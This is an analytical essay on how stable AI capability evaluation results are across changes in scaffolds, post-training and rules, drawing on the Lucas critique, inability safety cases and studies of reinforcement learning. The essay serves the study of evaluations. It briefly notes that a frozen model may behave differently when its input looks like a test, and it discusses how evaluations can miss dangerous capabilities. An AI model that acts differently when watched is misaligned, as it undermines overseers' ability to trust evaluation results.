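# Stability of capability evaluation results across changes in training and deployment

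## What a capability evaluation claims and what can change after it

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. Evaluators give the system tasks, such as finding the flaw in a program or answering graduate-level chemistry questions, and report how many it completes. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside researchers run their own. Nearly everyone who uses the result wants to know what the model will do inside a product, what its successor will do, or how fast the whole field is moving. A result is stable if it still holds after the model or its surroundings have changed.

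### The parts of an evaluation

Developers make a model in two main stages. In pre-training, they train it on a very large and varied set of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they adapt the base model for use through fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones). The training recipe is the data, methods and computing power used in both stages. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier capability gains came mostly from bigger pre-training runs, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing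 power at the time of use.

Weights alone cannot browse the web or run a program. A model needs a scaffold (also called a harness) to do these things, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. It also needs an inference budget, which is a limit on the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), time or money it may use on one attempt.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) illustrates all these parts. GAIA is a set of 466 tasks for general assistants that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave 139 of them to five models under three scaffolds, planned three attempts per question, and marked the answers with GAIA's official scoring program. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. Another has it write a plan, then execute the plan from a fresh prompt. The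 most elaborate divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. Starace also limited the inference budget by leaving the models' extended reasoning mode off, partly to control costs.

On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold moved the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points. The figure needs some care. It leaves out runs that a software defect had spoiled, and with those counted as failures the gap is 14 points. ReAct also kept a different set of tools from the other two scaffolds, so the comparison was not perfectly clean. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the gap was only 4 to 6 points. Still, it would be odd after this to speak of "the" GAIA score of Opus 4.7, and Starace calls single-scaffold numbers "scaffold-conditional estimates". A score belongs to the whole combination:

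score = f(model weights, scaffold, inference budget, tasks)

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) has a similar formula, but it treats the environment (outside websites, simulated worlds) and the scorer as separate arguments, while the version above counts both as part of the tasks. A regime is one fixed combination of training recipe, scaffold, inference budget and conditions of use. An evaluation measures f in one regime, or at best a few.

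Evaluators have some freedom in choosing the conditions under which they measure a model. Elicitation is their effort to get the model's best performance through prompting, tools, scaffolding or fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance they measured and the best anyone could have got from the same model. Nobody observes that best directly, so the gap becomes apparent only when someone else later gets a better result. No settled standard governs these choices. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that the US standards agency NIST closed in March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

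### Three predictions from one score

People draw three different predictions from a score, and they often slide from one to another without noticing.

Sometimes the prediction is about the same model in a new setting, where the weights stay the same but the scaffold, the budget or the tasks change. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an early example. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. After a project named Naptime put it in a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

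A prediction about a later version of the model is more exposed, because the weights change as well. This need not mean a whole new generation. Developers commonly keep fine-tuning a model after its release, so the version in use in June may not be the one that evaluators tested in March. For a simple example of such a prediction, take a developer who finds that a model cannot yet write basic programs and infers that the next version, with somewhat more training behind it, will not be able to hide a back door in a complicated one. (Models passed that particular point long ago.)

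A trend across models is different from a result about any one model. At the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Anyone who extends that trend to 2027 is making a claim about models that nobody had trained when the trend was measured, and whose training methods may differ from those of every model in the data.

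One of the three claims can fail while another still holds. A new scaffold that raised every model's score by the same amount would make the predictions for each tested model wrong but leave the slope of the trend unchanged. A change in training methods could alter the trend while every existing model kept the same score.

### The safety argument from incapability

Developers and governments act on these predictions. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, benchmarks are among the indicators for classifying a model by its systemic risk, and the classification brings heavier duties (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025, *Measurement to Meaning*). More commonly, a developer uses a result to argue that a model is safe to release because it lacks some dangerous capability.

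Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) call this an inability argument in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They write it out as a safety case, a structured argument for why a risk is acceptable, of the kind used in nuclear power and aviation. In their example, the developer first names a route to harm, in which a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can test that directly, so evaluators choose capture-the-flag exercises as proxy tasks, in which the player uses hacking skills to find a hidden string of characters. They set a threshold based on how well a cybersecurity apprentice does on the same exercises. Then they run the model and look for signs that they have failed to draw out its full ability. If the model stays below the threshold, the developer concludes that it cannot raise the non-expert to the apprentice's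 level.

Goemans and colleagues wrote in late 2024 that developers relied largely on arguments of this form. By 2025 the argument was failing in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models that year with additional safeguards, because they could not rule out through testing that the models would give novices meaningful help towards biological weapons.

Barnett and Thiergart find that safety cases of this type rely on two premises. The first is that a model that does not show a capability in testing is unlikely to do harm with it in deployment. The second is that warning signs appear early enough for evaluators to see them before the danger arrives.

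The premise about inability rests on two conditionals. Write D for the ability to do the dangerous task, P for the ability to do the proxy task and T for passing the test. The first conditional, D → P, means that any model that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy. The second, P → T, means that any model that can do the proxy will pass the test. If both hold, a model that fails the test can't do the dangerous task. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls the first conditional proxy task validity and the second adequate elicitation. Proxy task validity fails if there is a path to the harm that bypasses the proxy, and adequate elicitation fails if evaluators miss a prompt, tool or training method that would have worked. Someone must also have identified the dangerous task beforehand, through threat modelling.

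Even a sound argument establishes not-D only for the conditions under which the model was tested. The developer needs not-D to hold in actual use, perhaps a year later, with a scaffold that did not exist at the time of the test. The argument therefore also has to assume that the model could already do under test anything it will be able to do in later use. *Safety Cases* (2024) includes a very similar premise, that systems will remain unable to do the proxy tasks even as they learn, or as people modify them, during deployment. An evaluator who had cleared GPT-4 Turbo because of its 5% result would have relied on this premise, and it would have been false.

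The premise about warning signs concerns future models. Developers pick precursor capabilities, test each new model for them, and plan to stop or add precautions once one appears. For this to work, the precursor must be a prerequisite of the dangerous capability, and the gap between the two must be wide enough for a test to fall inside it. Suppose the dangerous capability arrives at three times the training compute at which the precursor appeared. Testing at every doubling of compute would catch the precursor in time, but testing at every fourfold increase might not. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart say that no method exists for predicting how large the gap is or whether there is one. The two capabilities may share a cause and appear together. A better algorithm may also take a model from the precursor to the dangerous capability with no extra compute, so Barnett and Thiergart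 want evaluators to track data quality, architecture and training set-ups as well as the size of the training run.

Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote both papers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. This is hard to dispute, because a success proves the ability, while a failure may only mean that nobody has yet found the right approach. The limit is less serious for practical decisions. Barnett and Thiergart accept that when the concern is misuse by people, evaluators only need to be better than likely attackers at eliciting the ability, though they doubt that current evaluations achieve even this. Goemans and colleagues propose that evaluators keep improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the returns diminish, and set thresholds low enough that later gains do not reach the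 danger level. Developers' frameworks call this a safety margin. Whether this approach is enough depends on how large the later gains are, which has to be measured.

### Predictive validity

Predictive validity is the degree to which a test result predicts a later outcome. The term comes from psychometrics, the theory of psychological testing. Salaudeen and colleagues treat it as a form of criterion validity, which is a test's agreement with an outside standard, and distinguish it from external validity, which is how well a result carries over to other settings. They quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." For example, a model's score on olympiad mathematics may be decent evidence of how it will do on textbook linear algebra but poor evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Similarly,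 a score on hacking exercises might predict very well how a model will do next week under the same scaffold, but almost nothing about its successor.

Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that even inferring "is capable at this" from "answered 80% correctly" presupposes some theory of what it means to be capable. Evaluators usually leave that theory unstated.

A model's benchmark scores can also hold steady while the model becomes less reliable. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of their more reliable counterparts.

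### Noise and instability

Evaluators who run the same test twice often get slightly different scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across 60,000 runs of six agent systems. The variation persisted at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to make a model always choose its most likely next token. This variation is noise, meaning scatter around the value of f while all its arguments stay fixed. Instability is a change in the value of f when one of its arguments changes.

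The two respond to different treatment, and the arithmetic shows why. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, splits the variance of an average score into components. Without the interaction terms, and for a single model, his formula comes down to roughly this:

variance ≈ σ²(tasks)/N + σ²(design)/V + σ²(runs)/(N × V × R)

Here N is the number of tasks, V the number of design variants (different prompts or, for agents, different scaffolds), and R the number of repeated runs of each. More runs shrink the last term, and more tasks shrink the first and last. The middle term shrinks only if the evaluator tries more designs. With a single scaffold (V = 1), it stays at full size no matter how many tasks or runs are added. The usual error bars omit this term, so adding tasks narrows them around a value specific to one design.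 A thousand more runs under ReAct would have made the ReAct score of Opus 4.7 more precise but would not have changed how far it was from the scores under other scaffolds.

How much this matters varies a good deal from test to test. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a large multiple-choice examination, four different wordings of the prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, a difference few people would worry about. On a safety benchmark where other models judged the answers, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and run-to-run noise for less than 0.5%. Repeating runs is therefore often a poor use of an evaluation budget. For coding tests, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends a pilot with two or three runs per problem, then usually spending the rest of the budget on more problems. This is sensible advice for improving precision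 within a regime, but it doesn't help establish whether a result holds outside it.

Messing's remedy for the design term is to sample several designs and average over them. This works for estimating how a model typically performs across designs that the evaluator can already list. But a safety argument depends on the best performance that anyone will get, which an average does not measure, and evaluators cannot yet sample next year's scaffolds. The Lucas critique describes a similar problem in economics. Relations estimated under one policy can shift when the policy changes, because people adapt to the change, and more data from the old policy do not help.

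## The Lucas critique and how far it applies to AI evaluations

By the early 1970s, economists were using large statistical models of the economy to forecast the next few quarters and to simulate the effects of changes in tax or monetary policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas accepted that the models did well at short-term forecasting, but argued that the policy simulations could, even in principle, provide no useful information about the policies' effects. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique, though Lucas wrote that little in it was new and pointed to earlier work by Frank Knight, Milton Friedman and John Muth.

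### Why an estimated relation depends on policy

The models had this general form:

s′ = F(θ, s, x)

Here s is the state of the economy today, s′ is its state in the next period, and x is whatever the government controls, such as tax rates. The full version also has a term for random shocks. The parameters θ are numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of an extra dollar of income that households spend. To evaluate a policy, an economist estimates θ, puts in a different path for x, and calculates the result. This works only if θ stays the same when the policy changes.

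Lucas thought that it generally would not. The numbers in θ summarise the decisions of households and firms, and these depend on what people expect to happen, including what they expect the government to do. Write λ for the policy rule, meaning the systematic way in which the government sets x. A new rule changes people's expectations, which changes their decisions and therefore θ:

s′ = F(θ(λ), s, x)

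A change in λ now alters both the path of x and the way the economy responds to x. An economist who holds θ fixed accounts only for the change in x.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by assuming that firms treat every tax change as permanent. But a credit meant to fight a recession works because firms expect it to end and so buy equipment sooner. Lucas calculated that a frequent but always short-lived credit would stimulate investment about seven times as much as a permanent one. For a more realistic credit, absent for five years on average and then available for one, the ratio was about 4.5. These figures are rough because he assumed that firms adjust fully within a year. He expected a more realistic delay to lower the ratio somewhat.

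An economist who knew the old θ without any measurement error would still mispredict the effects of the new policy, because the true θ would have changed.

### Forecasting well and predicting the effect of a change

A model can forecast well for years and still be useless for choosing a policy. Lucas explained this by looking at what forecasters did. They ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and shifted an equation up or down when its recent forecasts had all missed in the same direction. These practices make little sense if the parameters θ are fixed, since old data would then be as useful as new data.

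It does make sense if θ drifts. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had proposed a model in which θ takes a small random step each period:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + random step

After h periods, the variance of the accumulated change is h times the variance of one step. Suppose that θ typically moves by 0.05 per quarter. A forecaster who re-estimates θ every quarter is never far off, but over 100 quarters θ will typically have moved by about 0.5, and there is no limit to how far it can eventually go. Short-term forecasts can therefore be accurate even when the forecaster knows nothing about where θ will be in the long term.

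In *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* (1978), Lucas and Thomas Sargent made the point by distinguishing two kinds of forecast. An unconditional forecast predicts what will happen if things go on as they have been. They called this "sophisticated extrapolation", which requires no understanding of the economy. A conditional forecast predicts what would happen if a policymaker chose a particular course. To make one, an economist has to know which parameters the choice will leave unchanged, and a good record of unconditional forecasts doesn't show that.

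Lucas also rejected the idea that θ changes slowly enough for a conditional forecast to be roughly right for a few quarters. For example, if a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people will mostly keep up their spending because their long-run income has hardly changed. The share of disposable income that they spend therefore jumps at once.

### The Phillips curve with numbers

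The Phillips curve is the observed tendency for unemployment to be low and output high when inflation is high. Many economists in the 1960s treated it as a list of options a government could choose from. *Lucas Critique* (Ljungqvist, 2018) gives this as a classic example of the fallacy.

Lucas showed how such a curve could appear in the data even if no government could exploit it. Imagine a producer who sees the price of her own product rise. If only her price has gone up, it is worth producing more. If all prices have gone up, she gains nothing by it, because everything she buys costs more as well. At first she can't tell which has happened. Her price differs from what she expected by m + z, where m is a surprise in the general price level, with variance σm², and z is a change peculiar to her market, with variance σz². She observes only the sum. Her best estimate of z is the sum multiplied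 by

Ω = σz² / (σm² + σz²)

She raises her output by α times this estimate, where α measures how willing and able she is to shift production from one period to another. This depends on tastes and technology. Across many markets, the z terms average out to zero, which leaves

output above normal = αΩ × surprise inflation

Let α = 1 and σz² = 1, and suppose monetary policy has been fairly steady, with σm² = 1. Then Ω = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and inflation 2 percentage points higher than expected raises output by 1%. An economist with enough data from this period would find the slope of 0.5 and could use it to forecast.

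Suppose policy becomes erratic and σm² rises to 9. Ω falls to 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1, so the same surprise raises output by only 0.2%, because producers have learned that when their own price rises, all prices are usually rising. The slope is a fifth of what it was, although tastes and technology have not changed.

A change in average inflation causes a different failure. If people expect 2% inflation, the relation in the data is

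output above normal = 0.5 × (inflation − 2)

A government that treats this as a lasting trade-off might aim for 6% inflation and expect output to stay 2% above normal. But once people expect 6%, the number in the brackets becomes 6 and output returns to normal. In this case, the change in expectations shifts the intercept but not the slope.

Both calculations assume that people understand the new policy. If a government changes policy through a series of unannounced decisions, people find out gradually, and Lucas thought their response would then be impossible to predict from past data. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond have to tell them what the policy is.

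### The analogy with evaluations

A capability evaluation can be put in the same form. Let s be a model's score and s′ its later performance, or that of its successor. Let λ be the regime, including any rules that attach consequences to the score, and let θ be the relation between score and later performance. For instance, θ might include how many extra points of success on real work have accompanied ten extra points on a benchmark. An evaluator who estimates θ from past models and applies it to a new one assumes that θ has stayed the same. The analogy fits some changes much better than others.

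*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) applies the critique to world models, which are machine learning systems that learn to predict how an environment will develop. A world model that has learned an economy's underlying parameters separately from the policy rule can predict the effect of a new rule by substituting it for the old one. If the model has learned only how the economy behaved under the old rule, its predictions under the new one will be biased. This result requires the underlying parameters to stay fixed, which the paper explicitly assumes. Evaluators are usually in the second situation, since they have a score from one regime and no agreed list of underlying parameters comparable to tastes and technology.

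The arithmetic of the Phillips curve also applies to benchmark scores. Suppose each model's score is the sum of its general ability and a bonus from training aimed at the benchmark, and that the two are uncorrelated. If both have a variance of 1 across models, the best prediction of general ability from the score has a slope of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so a model that scores 4 points above average is probably about 2 points above average in ability. Now suppose a government attaches legal duties or contracts to the score. Some developers put great effort into the benchmark and others ignore it, so the variance of the bonus rises to 9. The slope falls to 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and a model that scores 4 points above average is now probably only about 0.4 points above average in ability.

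If every developer had made the same effort instead, all the scores would have risen together, and only the intercept would have changed. The analogy with Lucas's producers is incomplete, because the producers make the inference and also cause the change in output, while in evaluations the evaluator makes the inference and the developers change how reliable it is.

### Where the likeness is strict

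The critique applies most directly when people, most obviously developers, choose differently because of the test or the rules around it. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) describes a loop in which people accept a benchmark score as evidence of a broad capability, developers then optimise for the score, and the aim of development gradually becomes whatever the benchmark can detect. An estimate of θ made before this happened would be wrong afterwards, however carefully it was measured.

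The strength of the effect in practice is less clear. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made two estimates of models' capabilities, one from benchmarks on which a leading developer had publicly reported a result and one from benchmarks on which none had. The estimates from the publicised benchmarks were on average 0.12 units higher on the paper's scale, which it describes as a small difference. This is some evidence that the intercept shifts little. But unequal tuning across developers would change the slope, and an average gives little indication of how unequal the tuning was.

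Users also adapt, and may change the outcome that a model predicts. *Algometrics* (2026) studies this in finance, where traders who act on a forecast move the price it was meant to predict. In its worked example, the forecasting model with the lowest expected error on past data does worse as more traders adopt it, and loses its lead when adoption reaches about 0.44 on a scale that starts at zero. It recommends that evaluators state whether they assume passive prediction, small-scale trading or market-wide adoption. Most capability tests have no feedback this direct, but users who learn where a model fails will give it different work, which will change the mix of tasks on which its later performance depends.

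Training adapts the model itself, so a new reward in reinforcement learning changes how the model responds, much as a new tax changes a firm's investment plans. Firms respond to what they expect, and a developer may also change its plans as soon as a government announces a rule, but the model's weights change only once training under the new reward has begun. The analogy is close for predictions about a later version of a model, because both the developer and the training process may have responded to the earlier test.

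### Where the likeness is loose

A model with frozen weights does not re-optimise when it is put in a new scaffold. GPT-4 Turbo had the same weights before and after the Naptime project gave it a better scaffold, and the earlier result failed to hold only because the evaluation method did not account for the scaffold's effect.

Statisticians call this an omitted variable, meaning one that affects the outcome but is missing from the relation used to predict it. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly requires benchmarks to capture enough of the relevant structure of deployment to predict how a system will perform there. A test with a poor scaffold fails this requirement even if nobody has changed their behavior in response to it.

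Omitted variables and the Lucas critique call for different remedies. An evaluator can deal with an omitted variable by varying it. Once they have run the old model in the new scaffold, they know how it performs there, and that result will still hold next year. Under the Lucas critique, varying x within the old regime doesn't help, because the new regime changes the response to x. A frozen model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test, but earlier training fixed that response, so an evaluator could in principle uncover it by varying the input.

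Even so, the critique partly applies to predictions about a frozen model. The weights stay fixed, but people keep designing scaffolds to get around the weaknesses they have seen, sometimes in direct response to a published result.

Lucas noted that some drift in θ, such as that caused by technological change, has nothing to do with people's responses to policy. Similarly, a better training algorithm could steepen the trend in capabilities across models without anyone having reacted to a test or a rule. A bend in the trend is therefore weak evidence that the critique applies, although it makes the forecast wrong whatever the cause.

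### How much do estimated relations move?

The critique establishes that θ can change, but not by how much. Lucas and Sargent wrote that the question of whether a particular model is structural, meaning that its parameters stay the same under the interventions being considered, is "an empirical, not a theoretical, one". They believed the evidence had already shown that the models of their time were not structural. Models from the late 1960s had implied that the United States could hold unemployment at 4% with inflation at 4%. The same models implied that the inflationary policies of the 1970s would bring the lowest average unemployment of any decade since the 1940s, but it was the highest since the 1930s. Oil prices also rose sharply that decade, which makes it harder to attribute the models' failure to the change in policy.

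Ericsson and Irons (1995) later collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, they reported that they had found virtually no evidence for the critique and that many studies had refuted it for particular relations. They illustrated this with the demand for money in the United Kingdom. They tested for super exogeneity, meaning that a relation holds steady while the policy behind it changes.

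Lindé, in *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (2001), questioned whether such tests could have found anything. In a real business cycle model, an artificial economy of people who plan ahead, he confirmed that the critique was quantitatively important, but the super exogeneity test failed to detect it in small samples. If this is right, Ericsson and Irons's failure to find evidence for the critique is much weaker evidence against it than it seems.

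Several economists had found that the Federal Reserve changed how it set interest rates around 1980. Yet simple equations that predict US output and inflation from their own past values, with no role for expectations, often seemed to hold across the change. In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) asked whether both findings could be true in an economy where people look ahead.

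To find out, he generated artificial data from models of such an economy. The models ranged from modestly to implausibly forward-looking. Each sample had 120 quarters under one interest-rate rule and then 120 under another, and people in the model recognised the new rule immediately. He took three pairs of rules from published estimates of how the Federal Reserve had behaved before and after the change. He then fitted the simple equations to the data and applied a Chow test, which checks whether coefficients differ before and after a known date. He repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of model and rule pair.

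The critique was true in these artificial economies by construction, but it was very hard to detect. When there is no break, a test at the 5% level still gives a positive result about 5% of the time. Across the forward-looking models, the median rate of positive results was about 6% and the highest was 15.8%. The coefficients also changed little. One measure of how long inflation persists varied across the rules by 0.04 to 0.18, depending on the model.

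The result was sensitive to the assumed response of output to interest rates. When Rudebusch roughly doubled that response, from 0.09 to 0.2, the highest detection rate rose to 45%. He considered 0.2 fairly extreme, but acknowledged that many economists believe the true response is stronger than the data suggest. He also had to adjust two of the three pairs of rules because the early rules, as originally estimated, would have made the artificial economy unstable. His simulations therefore leave out what may have been the most drastic part of the historical change.

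He replied that Lindé's contrary result came from a less relevant model economy. Models of that type do not reproduce actual fluctuations well. Its policy rules concerned the money supply, whose interpretation is uncertain for much of the period, and the relations Lindé tested were very simple and no longer interested researchers much. These are reasonable grounds for preferring his own simulations as a guide to the postwar United States, but a test can still miss a real change in a short sample. More convincingly, he also compared the coefficients directly and found that they had barely moved.

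Economists have never fully agreed on how to interpret the Lucas critique. Francesco Sergi, who traced four decades of the debate, describes a theoretical reading, on which a model built up from individual decisions will have stable parameters, and an empirical reading, on which stability has to be tested against data. Rudebusch points out that stability tests have rejected several models that economists built specifically to withstand the critique, which is a problem for the theoretical reading.

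His explanation for the stability of the simple equations is useful beyond economics. For a modest change in the rule, the change in the estimated relation is roughly

Δθ ≈ (∂θ/∂λ) × Δλ

The relation remains stable if the rule has changed little (a small Δλ) or if θ depends only weakly on the rule (a small ∂θ/∂λ). *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) relies on a related argument by Eric Leeper and Tao Zha that if a policy change has modest enough effects, the public may take a long time to notice it, and the old estimates remain usable in the meantime. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) likewise treats it as crucial whether people see a change as a disturbance within a stable regime or as a new regime.

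For AI evaluations, this suggests considering both the size of the change and the sensitivity to it before deciding whether an old result still holds. A small round of fine-tuning after release may be a small Δλ, while a law that attaches heavy obligations to a benchmark score could be a large one, at least for developers near the threshold. Sensitivity can also differ between models, as it did in Starace's experiment with scaffolds. The same arithmetic applies there, although the cause was an omitted variable rather than a Lucas effect.

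Evaluators have less data than macroeconomists did. Rudebusch used thirty years of quarterly data on each side of the break, whereas a developer may replace a training recipe after only a few models. He also warned that an equation that had held through past policy changes might not hold through a change outside historical experience. A developer makes that kind of change when it moves much of its computing power into a kind of training it has barely used before.

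## Changes in the training recipe

A developer can change a model a great deal through post-training alone, so anyone predicting how a later version will perform has to judge how much further post-training could improve the same base model. Forecasters also often plot scores from different models against pre-training compute. This raises a related difficulty because it assumes that a given amount of compute will keep yielding about the same performance.

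### How much post-training adds

In March 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, published a study of how much GPT-4 had improved after pre-training, to get a rough idea of the safety margin evaluators should allow. It assembled 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a faulty server or answering hard science questions, and allowed 500,000 tokens per task, far more than an efficient solution would need. In the same simple scaffold, the base model completed 5% of the tasks and OpenAI's June 2023 release completed 30%. METR puts the gain at 26 percentage points (the two rates are rounded), about the same as the gain from switching its best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

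METR then tried to improve the agent further by changing the prompts, adding tools, and training a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. Success rose from 30% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise a model's abilities dramatically once someone has fine-tuned it competently for this kind of work.

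Both numbers have known weaknesses. METR spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, so 5% is probably too low. It also left out some groups of tasks on which an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo never succeeded, which may exaggerate the differences between agents. However, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface, which did not then offer reinforcement learning. This restriction mattered because reinforcement learning for reasoning produced the next large gains.

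Percentage points on one set of tasks are hard to compare with percentage points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into training compute. Take a model trained with compute C, and measure its score with the improvement. Then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is

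CEG = C′ / C

One of their cases is Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, yet on questions about facts, mathematics and dates it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 3.1 × 10²³. The gain was therefore at least 3.1 × 10²³ / 1.5 × 10²² ≈ 20, from fine-tuning that took about 0.1% as many operations as the original training. On translation the gain was about 1, meaning no improvement, even though one of the tools was a translator.

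Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain above 5 for most of the techniques they reviewed. They ran no experiments and often could give only a lower bound, so they have little confidence in any single figure. The differences between tasks for a single technique are more credible. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, the estimated gain was over 3,900 on following instructions and over 130 on some other language tasks, but there was no improvement on many others. Someone who tested only the last group would have concluded that the change in training had little effect.

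### Elicitation and creation

A higher score after training can mean that the model now does reliably what it used to do occasionally, or that it can do something it couldn't do before. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) calls the first elicitation and the second creation. Evaluators use "elicitation" in a similar sense, to mean drawing out an ability the model already has.

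A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so in a strict sense it can already produce nearly anything. Li and Liu therefore define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviors it can practically produce with finite sampling, search and training. Elicitation changes the probabilities of behaviors already in this set, while creation adds new behaviors to it.

They use a standard result about reinforcement learning to show how much can change without anything new coming within reach. Developers often reward good answers and also penalise the model for moving away from the base model. The best solution to this problem gives each answer y the probability

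q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

where p₀ is the base model's probability, R is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the base model is right 1% of the time. With β = 1, training raises this to only 2.7%. With β = 0.2, the weight on right answers grows by a factor of exp(5) ≈ 148, and the model is right 60% of the time. With β = 0.1 it is right more than 99% of the time. A modest change in one training setting can thus look like the sudden arrival of a new ability. But if the base model had been right only once in a million attempts, β = 0.2 would have brought it to about 0.015%, and a benchmark would still show nothing.

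In practice the rare case is even harder, because training can reward a right answer only if the model produces one. Some problems need a long chain of unlikely steps. Li and Liu argue that a model gets through these with help from search, tools or feedback on intermediate steps. They also argue that the name of the training method doesn't show whether training elicited an existing capability or created a new one. Plain imitation may create one if the examples come from a stronger model, even though reinforcement learning may only elicit what the model can already do. Their conceptual paper has no experiments and doesn't offer a single way to measure accessible support.

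Whether training elicits or creates capabilities matters to forecasters because it determines whether the base model sets a ceiling for its later versions. If training only elicits capabilities that the base model already has, an evaluator can estimate the ceiling now by letting the base model try each problem many times. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92% chance of being solved at least once in 256 attempts, so it would probably count as within reach even though a single attempt nearly always fails. If training creates new capabilities, the base model's results don't give a ceiling, however many attempts it makes.

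### Does reinforcement learning raise the ceiling?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model of 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, did extend what the model could solve.

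One objection is that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a problem as solved only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that reinforcement learning then helps at every k. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading the base model's solutions to competition problems it seldom got right. They found at least one valid derivation for five of the six clear cases, which is a very small sample. Their programming results are stronger evidence, because the base models overtook the trained ones there too, and a program is unlikely to pass every test by luck.

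*The Invisible Leash* (2025) also finds that current methods mostly preserve the range of problems the base model can solve instead of expanding it, though it notes that some researchers expect this only in subjects where the base model was already well trained. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that problems the base model never solves yield no reward, so the model learns nothing from the problems that would extend its range. It argues that a curriculum can overcome this.

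In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 120 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised success on the first attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model and the trained model both solved about 61%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%.

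One opening word probably could not create an ability, so at least that part of the gain looks like elicitation. However, the combined model solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts. That is clearly more than the trained model solved, but the lead over the base model could be chance. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also warn that a finite number of attempts cannot identify everything a model can produce.

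The evidence favours elicitation for small open models trained on mathematics and programming. It is much weaker for the largest developers, who can train for longer and let models use tools and act in simulated environments. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that reinforcement learning might go further with longer training and interaction with an environment. Even where the ceiling holds, it leaves a wide range of possible scores. Testing the base version of Qwen3-4B would have shown only that the next version would probably score between 10% and 61% on the first attempt.

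### A boundary fitted to thousands of models

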